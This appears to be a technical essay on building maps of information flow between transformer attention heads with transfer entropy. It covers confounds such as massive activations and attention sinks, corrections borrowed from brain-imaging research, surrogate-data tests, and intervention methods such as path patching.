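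For a single source, conditioning hides a fraction of F equal to the fraction of the source's variance that the conditioning set explains. In regressions on five other attention heads, those heads explained 76% of the variance of a head's key vectors on average. If head outputs behave like key vectors, conditioning on five such heads would hide about three quarters of F. A missing arrow between two highly correlated heads is therefore weak evidence that no information passes between them.

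### Sources of shared dynamics in a transformer

Transformers have several properties that could act as g. Signals such as the type of text, the topic and the trend with token position are the most likely to produce false links at a lag of one token, because they last for many tokens.

The identity of the current token usually has a short memory, but it affects every layer at once. It can therefore cause false links at a lag of zero tokens, a lag that a map of heads should include. In the earlier example with a memoryless g, the two heads share 0.303 nats at lag zero. This looks like a link from x to y if x is in the lower layer, and like an equally strong link from y to x if y is. Token difficulty could act in the same way. An unexpected word may change the output of many heads at once, and a difficult passage may keep them changed for some time.

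When a researcher treats layers as time steps, growth of the residual stream becomes a shared trend, so any two quantities that grow with the stream will be correlated across layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the average length of the stream vectors, excluding the first token, begins to rise around 40–60% of the way through the network and rises sharply near the end.

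The first token is the special case that researchers have studied most closely. A few values in its residual stream, called massive activations, can be hundreds of times larger than typical, or more. The same token is usually an attention sink, which means that many heads give it much of their attention whatever its content. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations cause both the sinks and a loss of variety in the middle layers' representations.

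### One token that dominates the representation

They measured the length of the first token's vector, the sink rate and an entropy at every layer of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. The sink rate is the share of heads whose average attention weight on the first token is at least 0.3. The entropy is high when a text's vectors spread over many directions and low when they lie mostly along a few.

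The main experiment used six models and about 7,500 school math problems. In most models, the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer somewhere in the first few layers. At the same point, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. In each model this happened at a fixed layer, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M, regardless of the input. The results were very similar on code, web text and another set of math problems. The evidence for the largest models, from 70 to 120 billion parameters, comes from a single problem.

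Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also correlated the changes from each layer to the next. Changes in the first token's length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models) and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later (standard deviation 0.25). LLaMA3 8B was an extreme outlier because its first token is already very long in almost every layer, leaving little change to correlate. In a network with a few dozen layers, one huge jump largely determines a correlation, so the −0.9 mostly reflects length and entropy jumping at the same layer.

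The theorem in the paper explains why they must. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then σ₁², the largest total squared length that lies along any one direction, satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof is that the first token's own direction contains M + αR, and the best direction must contain at least that much. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the first with a vector of length 1,000 and the others with vectors of length 1. M is then 1,000,000 and R is 999, so a single direction contains at least 99.9% of the total even if α is zero. A second result in the paper uses this to derive an upper limit on the entropy. In this example the limit is about 0.02 bits out of a possible 10.

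This holds for any set of vectors in which one is far larger than the rest. It doesn't limit how much the other 999 vectors vary among themselves, and it no longer applies once the first token is left out.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined saved versions of three Pythia models to find out when the pattern appears in training. The massive activation, the low entropy and the sinks were all absent at step 1, present around step 1,000, and remained until training ended at step 143,000. The comparison included no versions between steps 1 and 1,000, so the three effects could have emerged at different times within that interval. The test also used only one prompt.

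The strongest causal evidence comes from LLaMA3 8B. Removing only what the first layer's feedforward block adds to the first token kept that token's vector within twice the length of the others, instead of at least 100 times longer. Entropy remained at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate dropped from 0.85–1.0 to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage, and eliminating the loss of entropy required removing all the stages. In some cases, however, the sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

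### Sinks without massive activations

Later work makes those exceptions less surprising. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch to see whether attention sinks and massive activations always occur together. The table shows some of the results. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the heads.

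| Version of the model | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Twice as much training text | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Trained to predict only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third versions predicted text about as well as the standard one and kept their sinks, but had much smaller activations. The last version had few sinks and enormous activations. So the link that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in LLaMA3 8B seems to be a property of that trained model rather than something every transformer needs. A researcher mapping information flow therefore has to check for sinks and massive activations separately.

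Sun and colleagues think that sinks serve as a makeshift switch. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token holds useful information for a head, it must still attend to something, and the first token is always available. When they gave each head an explicit switch that depended on the current activations, the sink ratio fell to 6.4%.

### Where massive activations begin

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the massive activations first emerge at a single layer, which is layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. In the smaller Qwen3 4B, the layer was the same for every kind of task tested and for texts from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. After that layer, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input.

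Sun and colleagues describe how one or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that without residual connections, massive activations still arise but largely fail to spread to later layers.

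Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on its content. When Sun and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text, at least 98% developed massive activations in each of the seven models, though the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same transformation to it in every text. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop massive activations too, because early attention heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

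Sun and colleagues explain the extreme values by assuming that the feedforward block's activation function leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens. But in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the extreme values to a single coordinate of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 at the first token of one test sequence, while every other coordinate at that token was below 2 in magnitude. The resulting activations can reach about 400.

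To test this, Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers and moved the largest one to coordinate 894. The output had massive activations, but it had none when they moved the largest number to coordinate 0 or 1742. This is good evidence that the coordinate controls the effect in this block, since random numbers contain no information about text or token position.

Studies do not always agree on the layer where the massive activation emerges. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented it in LLaMA3 8B by changing the first layer, whereas Shi and colleagues report that it emerges at layer 6 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The models are not identical, and the two groups used different criteria. Measuring the layer in the model being mapped would be safer than taking it from a published list.

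### From a dominant component to a false arrow

These findings show that many transformers have a very large component that most of their layers share, but not that this component distorts any particular map of information flow. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured lengths, directions and attention weights, not transfer entropy between components. A constant carries no information, and the massive activation at the first token is nearly the same in every text. If a researcher records activations only at the hundredth token of each text, the data don't directly include the first token's activation.

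Including the first token in the same series as ordinary tokens can produce a false link. Suppose the lengths of the stream vector in two layers vary independently of each other over 1,000 tokens, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens. At the first token only, both lengths are higher by 1,000. The Gaussian formula then gives a mutual information of 3.1 nats between the two layers, all of it due to that token.

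Transfer entropy at a lag of one token is estimated at about 0.26 nats in each direction, although the true value is zero. The second layer's past would normally predict its next value well, but the regression has to give that past a coefficient close to zero, because anything larger would predict a gigantic value at the second token. Adding the first layer to the regression lets the two layers' spikes cancel, so the second layer's past becomes usable again. The resulting improvement is attributed to the first layer, even though it comes from the second layer's own history.

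Maps of heads are less prone to this error than maps of whole layers. Heads read the residual stream after normalisation, and Sun and colleagues show that no normalised value can exceed the square root of the number of coordinates, however large it was before. A head's output at the first token may therefore be ordinary in size.

For heads, attention sinks are probably the greater concern, because their strength varies with the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts with strong and weak sinks, drawn from 20,000 web texts, and found that they differed mostly in the middle and last layers. A head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing to the stream. If many heads attend to the sink at the same tokens, their output norms will fall and rise together, and the heads that do so most consistently will look like senders. Differences between whole prompts do not show that heads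 switch together from token to token, so this would need to be measured in a given model.

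## Removing the shared component and testing what is left

When many heads follow the same signal, a researcher can subtract it from the recordings, hold it fixed in the calculation, or measure how large a link it produces by itself. Each method can leave false links in place, and most can also delete real ones. The controls below run roughly from the easiest to the most informative, and it makes sense to apply them in that order.

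### Position and token identity

The researcher can remove a trend with token position by running the model on many texts, averaging each head's signal across texts at every position, and subtracting these averages from the head's signal in each text. If the trend is the same in every text, this removes it completely, along with the false link of 0.163 nats that a steady trend produced between heads x and y.

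But trends usually differ between texts. Suppose the steepness of the rise varies between texts with a standard deviation of half its average, and the researcher subtracts both the average trajectory and each text's own mean. Both heads still rise in steep texts, and both now fall in flat ones. The false link is still 0.059 nats, far above the threshold of 0.0015 for 10,000 tokens and a million pairs. Subtracting the average trajectory also doesn't remove the effects of topic or text type, which change at different places in different texts.

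Token identity needs similar treatment, because two heads that react to the same word will look connected at a lag of zero tokens. The researcher averages each head's signal over all occurrences of a token and subtracts that average wherever the token occurs. It makes sense to do the same for the next token, since one word often predicts another. If a token occurs only once, each head's average equals its signal at that token, so the subtraction sets every head's signal to exactly zero there and creates a new shared event. Computing the averages on separate texts and grouping rare tokens avoids this.

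The main risk is that one head may be sending token identity to another. Some heads copy information about the previous token forward for later heads to use. Regressing out that token's identity would remove this link from the map, even though an intervention would confirm it. So a link that disappears at this step could be false, or it could be a simple case of real routing.

### Subtracting the average head

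Topic, text type and token difficulty have no fixed place in a text, but they should show up in the average over all heads at each token. Subtracting that average removes whatever the heads have in common at that moment. It also creates correlations of its own. After subtraction the N signals add up to zero at every token, so when one is high the others must be low on average. If the original signals are independent and have the same variance σ², each new signal has variance σ²(1 − 1/N), and each pair has covariance −σ²/N. The correlation is

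$$r = \frac{-\sigma^2/N}{\sigma^2(1-1/N)} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

For 1,024 heads this is −0.001, which hardly matters. For 32 layers it is −0.03, and for five groups of heads it is −0.25.

Subtracting the average distorts correlations much more when one component dominates. For example, if one of 32 unrelated layers has 1,000 times the variance of the others, as can happen when a recording includes massive activations, the average mostly follows that layer. Subtracting the average then puts a copy of the dominant signal into every other layer, which gives two unrelated ordinary layers a correlation of 0.49.

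Regression is gentler because it subtracts from each layer only the multiple of the average that fits that layer best. The ordinary layers stay almost uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of −0.18 with the dominant layer, which would make the dominant layer look like a hub on a map. Regression also removes 97% of the dominant layer's variance, and nearly all of what remains is the sum of the other layers' signals with the sign reversed.

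Scaling every signal to the same variance first prevents this problem, though a large group of heads that rise and fall together can still dominate the average. Some researchers remove the first principal component instead of the average. This component is the weighted sum of the signals whose variance is largest, and in the 32-layer example it is essentially the dominant layer. Removing it leaves the other layers unchanged but deletes every link to or from the dominant layer, including real ones.

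Regression works well if all heads follow the shared signal at the same time, but less well if their delays differ. With heads x and y from the earlier example, regressing out the average of 20 other heads reduces the false link to almost nothing. If x follows the signal one token before the average does and y one token after it, the false link at a lag of one token falls only from 0.133 to 0.030 nats. Brain imaging has the same problem, because slow oscillations in the blood reach different regions at different times. Erdoğan, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression*, therefore adjust the average for each region's delay before removing it. For heads, one could similarly shift the average to the lag at which it fits each head best.

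### The dispute over the brain's global signal

Neuroscientists have argued about this step for years. In brain scans, it is called global signal regression because it uses regression to remove the global signal, the average over all measured points. In 2005, a widely cited study that used it reported two large brain networks whose activity moved in opposite directions. Four years later, two papers showed that the regression necessarily produces negative correlations. One advised researchers to stop using it. The other favored using it, finding that the regression could not have produced several features of the two networks and that it improved the match with anatomy.

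Murphy and Fox, who came from opposite sides of the debate, then wrote a joint review, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017). They agree that after the regression, a region's coefficients with all measured points must average exactly zero. But the mathematics doesn't determine which regions become negative, or whether they are the same in different people. They compare deciding whether to remove the shared signal to studying ripples on a pond on a windy day. Someone studying the wind's direction has to keep the motion common to the whole pond, but someone looking for where a pebble fell in may have to remove it.

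*The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* (Gotts, Saad and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation of two groups of people, each with three patches of brain and correlations of 0.5 inside each patch. The groups differed only in that patches 1 and 2 also had a correlation of 0.5 with each other in the second group. Regressing out the average signal made the groups differ significantly everywhere, including inside patch 3. Patches 1 and 2 contributed most to the average, so they lost most when it was removed. In real scans of 31 autistic young people and 29 others, the regression changed the rank order of the correlations and reversed the direction of group differences.

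Removing the global signal also affects directed links, although comparisons between groups may hold up better than that simulation suggests. *Altered Causal Connectivity of Resting State Brain Networks in Amnesic MCI* reports that removing it significantly changed the directed links within each group but left the differences between patients and controls much the same.

The best argument for the regression is that much of the global signal does not come from neurons. Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, simultaneously recorded brain scans, electrical brain activity, heart rate and breathing, and analysed data from 11 people. Heart rate and breathing explained significantly more of the global signal than electrical activity did. The regression weakened connections due to heart rate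 and breathing but preserved those associated with two of the main brain rhythms.

This argument does not apply to transformers, because they have no heartbeat to contaminate the signal. Everything in the average head is part of the model's computation, so removing it can't be justified as removing noise. Removing it changes the question to which heads are related beyond what they share with the rest.

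### Conditioning on the shared signal

A researcher can also leave the recordings as they are and include the shared signal in the calculation. If z is that signal, the conditional transfer entropy from A to B is

$$T_{A\to B\mid Z} = I(y_{t+1}\,;\,x_t \mid y_t, z_t)$$

Conditioning can also show that a link is indirect. In *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, three units formed a chain in which Z drove Y and Y drove X. Transfer entropy from Z to X was positive, but conditioning on Y reduced it to about zero.

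Nobody records the shared signal directly, and the average of other heads only approximates it, so part of the false link remains. In the two-head example, suppose the other heads follow the signal as noisily as y does, each with independent noise of variance 1. The average of 20 such heads has a noise variance of 0.05.

| Included in the calculation besides y's own past | False link from x to y (nats) |
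|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.119 |
| Average of 5 other heads at the present token | 0.027 |
| Average of 20 other heads at the present token | 0.005 |
| Average of 41 other heads at the present token | 0.0015 |
| Average of 20 other heads at the present and next tokens | 0.0002 |

With 20 heads, the false link is 25 times smaller but still three times the threshold for 10,000 tokens. With 41 heads, it falls just below the threshold, but a longer recording would lower the threshold and the link would exceed it again. Adding the average at the next token helps most, because y at the next token follows the shared signal's value at that token rather than its earlier value.

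Using the next token is risky if the average includes heads that receive something from A or B. Under the wiring rule, each head can affect only layers above its own on fixed text, so B must be above A to receive anything from it. An average over the other heads in A's layer and the layers below is therefore safe, because it contains nothing that A or B sent, at any token.

Conditioning on even a safe average can make a real link look weaker than it is. The average of 20 heads explains 87% of the variance of x. If x drove y with a response as large as y's noise, conditioning on that average would reduce the transfer entropy from 0.347 nats to about 0.06, by Cattafesta and colleagues' formula. The link would still be easy to detect with 10,000 tokens, but the map would understate its strength.

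### When conditioning adds information

Adding a condition can do more than remove false links. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) shows this with two examples based on the exclusive-or operation (⊕), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

In the first example, X is a fair coin at every step, and Y's next value depends on both:

$$y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus y_t$$

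In one example, the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, which is all the information in Y's next value. But X's past alone reveals nothing about that value. We could just as well start with X's past and then add Y's, and the whole bit would seem to come from Y. The information comes from the two pasts together, so James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overestimates the flow from X.

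In the second example, X and Y are both fair coins and determine a third series:

$$z_{t+1} = x_t \oplus y_t$$

Now the transfer entropy to Z is zero from both X and Y, although together they determine Z completely. If we also condition on the other source, the transfer entropy of each link is one bit, so the two links add up to two bits even though Z has only one.

Conditioning removes redundancy and adds synergy. In both examples, neither source alone carries information about the target, so all the information that appears after conditioning is synergy.

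I think the first example is less damaging to routing maps than it looks. Flipping X always flips Y's next value, so X causally affects Y and an arrow from X to Y is correct, but labeling it "one bit from X" is wrong. The second example is more serious, because transfer entropy misses two real links. It also defeats a common way of choosing what to condition on, which starts with the source that is most informative by itself and adds others one at a time. Here no source is informative by itself, so the search selects none.

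Conditioning on an average of heads can even create a link where there was none. Suppose two properties of the text are independent fair coins at every token. Head A follows the first immediately, and head B follows the second one token later, so transfer entropy from A to B is zero. Half of the other heads follow the first property and half follow the second, all immediately. Their average is halfway between its extremes half the time, when exactly one of the two properties is present. A's value then reveals B's next value, so the conditional transfer entropy is half a bit. The wiring rule doesn't prevent this, because the average contains nothing that A or B sent. Comparing the maps with and without conditioning will at least show which links appear only with it.

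### Intrinsic transfer entropy

Two years later, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, proposed a measure that leaves out synergy. They borrow an idea from cryptography. Imagine that one person sees x_t, another sees y_{t+1}, and an eavesdropper sees y_t. Information flows from X to Y only to the extent that the first two could agree on a secret key that the eavesdropper could not work out. That rate is hard to calculate, so they use an upper limit, the intrinsic mutual information:

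$$\min_{\bar y}\; I(y_{t+1}\,;\,x_t \mid \bar y_t)$$

where ȳ_t is any version of y_t with some of the detail blurred or erased. In the first exclusive-or example, erasing y_t completely brings the value to zero, so the whole bit counts as synergy. Delayed mutual information minus the intrinsic flow is called shared flow, and transfer entropy minus the intrinsic flow is called synergistic flow.

This does not solve the problem of shared dynamics. In the two-head example, x and the next value of y share 0.23 nats of information. Y's own past contains only 0.11 nats about that next value, and blurring can't increase this amount. The intrinsic flow from x to y is therefore about 0.12 nats, nearly equal to the transfer entropy, even though x sends nothing. The heads share this information because both follow the same signal in the text, which y's past only partly reveals.

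The measure may still be useful for describing links that have passed other tests. In *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020), James and colleagues apply it to simulated groups with leaders and followers and report that it distinguishes the two roles better. However, it produced more false links than transfer entropy in *Inferring directional interactions in collective dynamics* (De Lellis, Ruiz Marín and Porfiri, 2022), which studied a leader that changes state at random and a follower that sometimes copies it. The values the measure takes by chance have a narrow spread, so its significance threshold is low and false links pass more easily. James and colleagues now recommend using transfer entropy to test whether there is a flow and the intrinsic measure to quantify its strength.

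### Restricting the analysis to quiet periods

Neurons grown in a dish alternate between scattered activity and bursts in which nearly all of them fire together. In *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues (2012) wanted to find the connections in such cultures from recordings of calcium fluorescence, a glow that brightens when a neuron fires. They simulated an hour of activity in networks whose connections they knew. Then they divided the recording into seven ranges by the network's average brightness and computed transfer entropy separately in each.

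A map's score is the share of true links it includes when the threshold for drawing a link is low enough to admit 10% of all possible false links. Guessing would score 10%. The map scored about 70% in the quietest range, about 45% in the next three, and no better than guessing in the two ranges with the strongest bursts.

The quietest range had an advantage partly because it contained far more data. When Stetter and colleagues used the same number of observations in every range, the quietest one performed almost at chance, because noise obscured its few spikes, and the second range performed best. They therefore kept everything below the top of the second range, which excluded the bursts but preserved most of the data.

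Ordinary transfer entropy on the full recording did worse than guessing, partly because neurons often influence each other within a single camera frame. Including these same-frame influences improved the maps a great deal, and excluding bursts improved them further. A transformer map needs links at a lag of zero tokens for a similar reason.

The method left many errors. In one reconstructed network, only 4% of the one-way connections were among the strongest 10% of links, and 85% of those came with a false link in the opposite direction. In another, the method falsely linked two unconnected neurons in about 20% of the cases where they had a common source. *Transfer Entropy Reconstruction and Labeling of Neuronal Connections from Simulated Calcium Imaging* (Orlandi, Stetter and colleagues, 2014) also found that the method works reliably only if neurons fire above a small minimum rate in the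 quiet periods between bursts.

Other neuroscientists have deliberately analysed activity during bursts. In *Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development*, neurons that fired early in a burst tended to appear as transmitters of information, those that fired in the middle as mediators, and those that fired late as receivers. These roles may be real, since bursts spread from neuron to neuron, but neurons that respond to a common signal with different delays would produce the same pattern. And in Stetter and colleagues' simulations, the maps made during strong bursts were unrelated to the actual connections.

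For a transformer, the researcher could keep only the transitions at which the average over heads is close to its usual value. If the range is very narrow, this amounts to conditioning on the average, and it would leave the same 0.005 nats in the two-head example with 20 other heads. This method does not require heads to respond linearly to the shared signal. However, it needs more data, because keeping a tenth of the tokens makes the threshold ten times higher. It also misses a signal that raises half of the heads and lowers the other half, since their average stays the same. The resulting map describes only the tokens that were kept. If two heads exchange information mainly at the start of a block of code, when many others also become active, restricting the data removes the tokens at which most of the exchange happens.

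### Surrogate data

A researcher can estimate how large a link the shared signal would produce without any routing, instead of trying to remove the signal. This requires surrogate data that preserves the shared signal but not the routing. Most of the usual methods for generating such data partly destroy both.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys besides the link |
|---|---|---|
| Shift A's series along the text | Each head's own memory, and very slow trends | Shared signals that last for less than the shift |
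| Take A from one text and B from another | Each head's own memory, and the average trend with position | Shared topic, text type and token identity |
| Shuffle A among transitions with similar values of B and of the average head | A's relation to B's present and to the average head | A's own memory, and shared signals missing from the average |
| Simulate heads that follow only the shared signal | The shared signal, as far as the simulation includes it | Shared signals missing from the simulation |

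Shifting is the most common method and gives the least protection. In the two-head example, the shared signal's correlation with itself is only 0.005 after 50 tokens, so the shifted recordings would show almost no link and the false 0.119 nats would look highly significant. Shorter shifts keep more of the shared signal, but they may also keep part of a real link if an attention head fetches information from many tokens back.

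Exchanging texts is better for detecting a trend with position, since every text has one. Xifra-Porxas and colleagues did the equivalent with people, comparing one person's brain scan with another's heartbeat and electrical activity. A link that is stronger than in these surrogates could still come from the topic. To control for that, the researcher can pair texts built on the same template, such as two stories that differ only in the names. Their structure matches token by token, so the exchange mainly breaks the link through the names.

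James and colleagues used the shuffling method in a stock market study that offers a useful analogy. They recorded whether each of 252 stocks and the S&P 500 index rose on each of 2,261 days. Most of the flows were below 0.005 bits, and chance contributed 0.0003 to 0.0006 bits. To test a flow from one series to another, they shuffled the sender's values separately within the days the receiver rose and the days it did not. This preserved the strong tendency of stocks and the index to move together on the same day. They found a significant intrinsic flow from the index to 80 of the stocks, but none from any stock to the index.

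A stock index is just a weighted average of stock prices, yet it can look like a sender to the stocks in it. The average of a set of heads could look like a sender to those heads in the same way, although it is not a component and has no output of its own. For heads, one would shuffle within groups of transitions that have similar values of both B and the average head. This treats the transitions as interchangeable, but neighbouring tokens are not, so the shuffle is safest with one transition per text.

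The most direct test uses simulated heads. The researcher estimates how strongly, and with what delay, each real head follows the average, then generates artificial heads that follow it in the same way but have independent noise with the right amount of memory. In the two-head example, such a simulation would produce links of about 0.119 nats, so the observed link would no longer stand out. Xifra-Porxas and colleagues similarly built artificial brain scans whose fluctuations came only from heart rate and breathing, then compared the connections in them with those in real scans. However, the average may contain real routing. If one head sends to hundreds of others, its message will be included in the shared signal, and the simulation will reproduce the resulting links, making them look false.

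### Links that the wiring forbids

When a transformer processes fixed text, no head can send information to another head in the same or a lower layer, which provides a control that isn't available in brains. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 539,648 ordered pairs of heads where transfer is impossible and 507,904 where it is possible. Any transfer entropy measured in the impossible direction must come from shared dynamics, estimation error or another source unrelated to routing.

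This gives a direct estimate of how many arrows on a map are false. Suppose 2,000 permitted pairs and 500 forbidden pairs score above some threshold. If false links are equally common in both groups, about 470 of the 2,000 permitted arrows are false, or 24%. That error rate may be acceptable for a list of candidates to test by intervention, but not for conclusions about hubs or clusters. Novelli and Lizier (2020), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, warn that even a few false links can distort measures of a network's structure.

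The researcher can recount the forbidden links after every control, without knowing what the shared signal is. If regressing out the average head removes that signal, their number should fall towards the level expected by chance. If it doesn't, or if new forbidden links appear, something is wrong with the correction.

At a lag of zero tokens, mutual information has no direction, so only pairs of heads within a layer are useful for this test. These pairs may overstate the problem for pairs in different layers, since heads in the same layer read exactly the same residual stream.

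The apparent flow through forbidden links sets a floor, and the recording does not support permitted links at or below it. A permitted link above the floor may still be false. For a single pair of heads, the flow in the forbidden direction can be a poor guide to the false flow in the permitted one. In the two-head example, the false link was 0.119 nats from x to y and 0.009 from y to x. If x is in the lower layer, the small flow from y to x would make shared dynamics look unimportant, even though the false link in the permitted direction is 13 times as large. Comparing whole groups of pairs helps only if the heads that follow the shared signal most cleanly are spread over all layers. If most of them are in low layers, false links will mainly point upwards, and the floor will be too low.

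The floor can also be too high, because the top layers predict the next token and the bottom layers then respond to it. This produces a forbidden link without any shared drift. The effect is strongest for senders in high layers, so a threshold based on them may be too strict for a head in layer 5. Regressing out the next token's identity should remove much of the effect, since that token largely determines what the lowest heads do. Another option is to compare each permitted link only with forbidden links whose senders are in nearby layers.

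### When the shared part is the message

All of these methods treat what heads have in common as a nuisance, but sometimes it is information that one head has sent to the others. James and colleagues measured this in another pair of chaotic units, in which only x drives y. The intrinsic flow peaked when x supplied about 33% of y's input. Above roughly 43%, the units synchronised and all of the flow was shared. Subtracting the shared part would then have removed the only link in the system when it was strongest.

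In a transformer, the more likely case is a head that broadcasts to many others. Suppose head A produces a new random value at every token, and 200 heads in higher layers receive it one token later, each with noise of the same variance as the signal. All 200 links are real, and the transfer entropy from A to each receiver is 0.347 nats. Conditioning also on the average of the other 199 receivers at the later token reduces this to 0.0025 nats per link. Regressing that average out of the recordings has much the same effect.

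Subtracting an average taken only over A's layer and the layers below would leave these links intact, because that average includes none of the receivers. But if the lower heads follow the same signal as A, it wouldn't show whether the links are routing or shared drift. Suppose A and heads in many other layers become active on code. The shared signal is routed information if A detects code first and the other heads rely on its output, but not if each head detects code independently. Both arrangements can produce the same recordings, with the same averages, delays and transfer entropies. They differ only in what happens to the other heads when someone changes A.

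## Testing a link by changing the network

Researchers have built several tools for changing a component and observing what happens, and others that use less compute to calculate a head's contribution without changing anything. Many of these tools show only that a head matters to the model's final answer. A routing claim also requires evidence that a specific component receives information from that head.

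### Calculating what each head adds

Attention weights are quick to collect but don't reflect the length of the vectors they multiply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common extension called attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the output. Rollout also leaves out vector length at every layer, and it traces routes between tokens, not heads.

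It is more accurate to calculate the vectors themselves. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, split what an attention layer writes at a token into one vector for each head and each source token. They then score each vector z_j by how close it is to the total y, which also includes what was already in the residual stream:

$$\text{importance}(z_j)=\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},\qquad p_j=\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\right)$$

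Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) add up to (4, 1), their importances are 0.6 and 0.4. The algorithm starts at the model's prediction, works down through the layers, and keeps every link whose importance exceeds a threshold.

One test used GPT-2 small and a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ferrando and Voita's routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by intervention. Finding the routes took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on interventions. The routes also included several heads missing from the earlier results. Most of these were just as active in sentences with three different names, so they seem to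 do general work that the task shares with other text.

However, the score can miss real contributions. If (5, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 0), the second vector scores zero, although removing it would raise the total by a quarter. Massive activations can also hide ordinary heads. Suppose a head supplies a tenth of a stream vector whose absolute values sum to 100, and nothing cancels, so its importance is 10%. If another coordinate also holds a massive activation of 1,000 that the head did not write, the head's importance drops to 0.9%. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 1% and 4%, so the map would omit the head even though its output has not changed.

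### Removing and replacing outputs

Ablation removes a head's output, most simply by setting it to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues point out that later layers may rely on the head's average output. They got noisy results from zeroing, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with an average. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the information about who was named twice.

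Activation patching replaces the output with the head's output on one other text. It normally takes one run of the model per head. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing an output from a to a′ on some measure L of the model's answer:

$$\Delta L \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all heads in the model using only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes all the derivatives. Edge attribution patching extends this method to links between components.

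The estimate assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, which is often false for attention. If a head attends to only two tokens and one scores 6 higher than the other, the higher-scoring token gets an attention weight of 0.998. A patch that reverses the scores lowers that weight to 0.002, but the derivative predicts a fall of only 0.03. A later version of edge attribution patching reduces this error by averaging derivatives along the path from a to a′.

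Ablation and activation patching both change A's output, and every component above A can respond to that change. The final answer combines all of those responses, so neither method shows which component received information from A.

### Path patching on an induction circuit

Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the model's inputs unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced the method, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths through a network. The paper tested it on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

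Suppose a model splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model should predict "athan". The standard explanation involves two attention heads. At the token "athan", a previous-token head records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "athan" and copy it as the prediction. The information enters the induction head through its keys, the vectors that determine where it attends.

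Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward blocks. From the attention patterns, they picked head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) as the sender and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, as the receivers. They ran the model on 100,000 passages of web text, each 300 tokens long. Replacing everything that passes through the two induction heads with activations from another, randomly chosen text changed the model's loss (its prediction error) by an average of 0.702 per token, ignoring sign.

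They then restored the queries and values of the induction heads, and let their keys depend on the original text only through head 0.0. The average change in loss fell to about 0.33, so this hypothesis explained 53.3% of the baseline effect. The result supports the link, but the restored queries and values also contribute to the 53.3%. To isolate the link, one would compare this score with the score when head 0.0's output also comes from the other text.

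The standard explanation also restricts the other inputs, with the induction heads' queries and values depending only on the current token, read directly from the stream. With all three restrictions applied, the proportion explained was much lower, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had to add paths to raise it.

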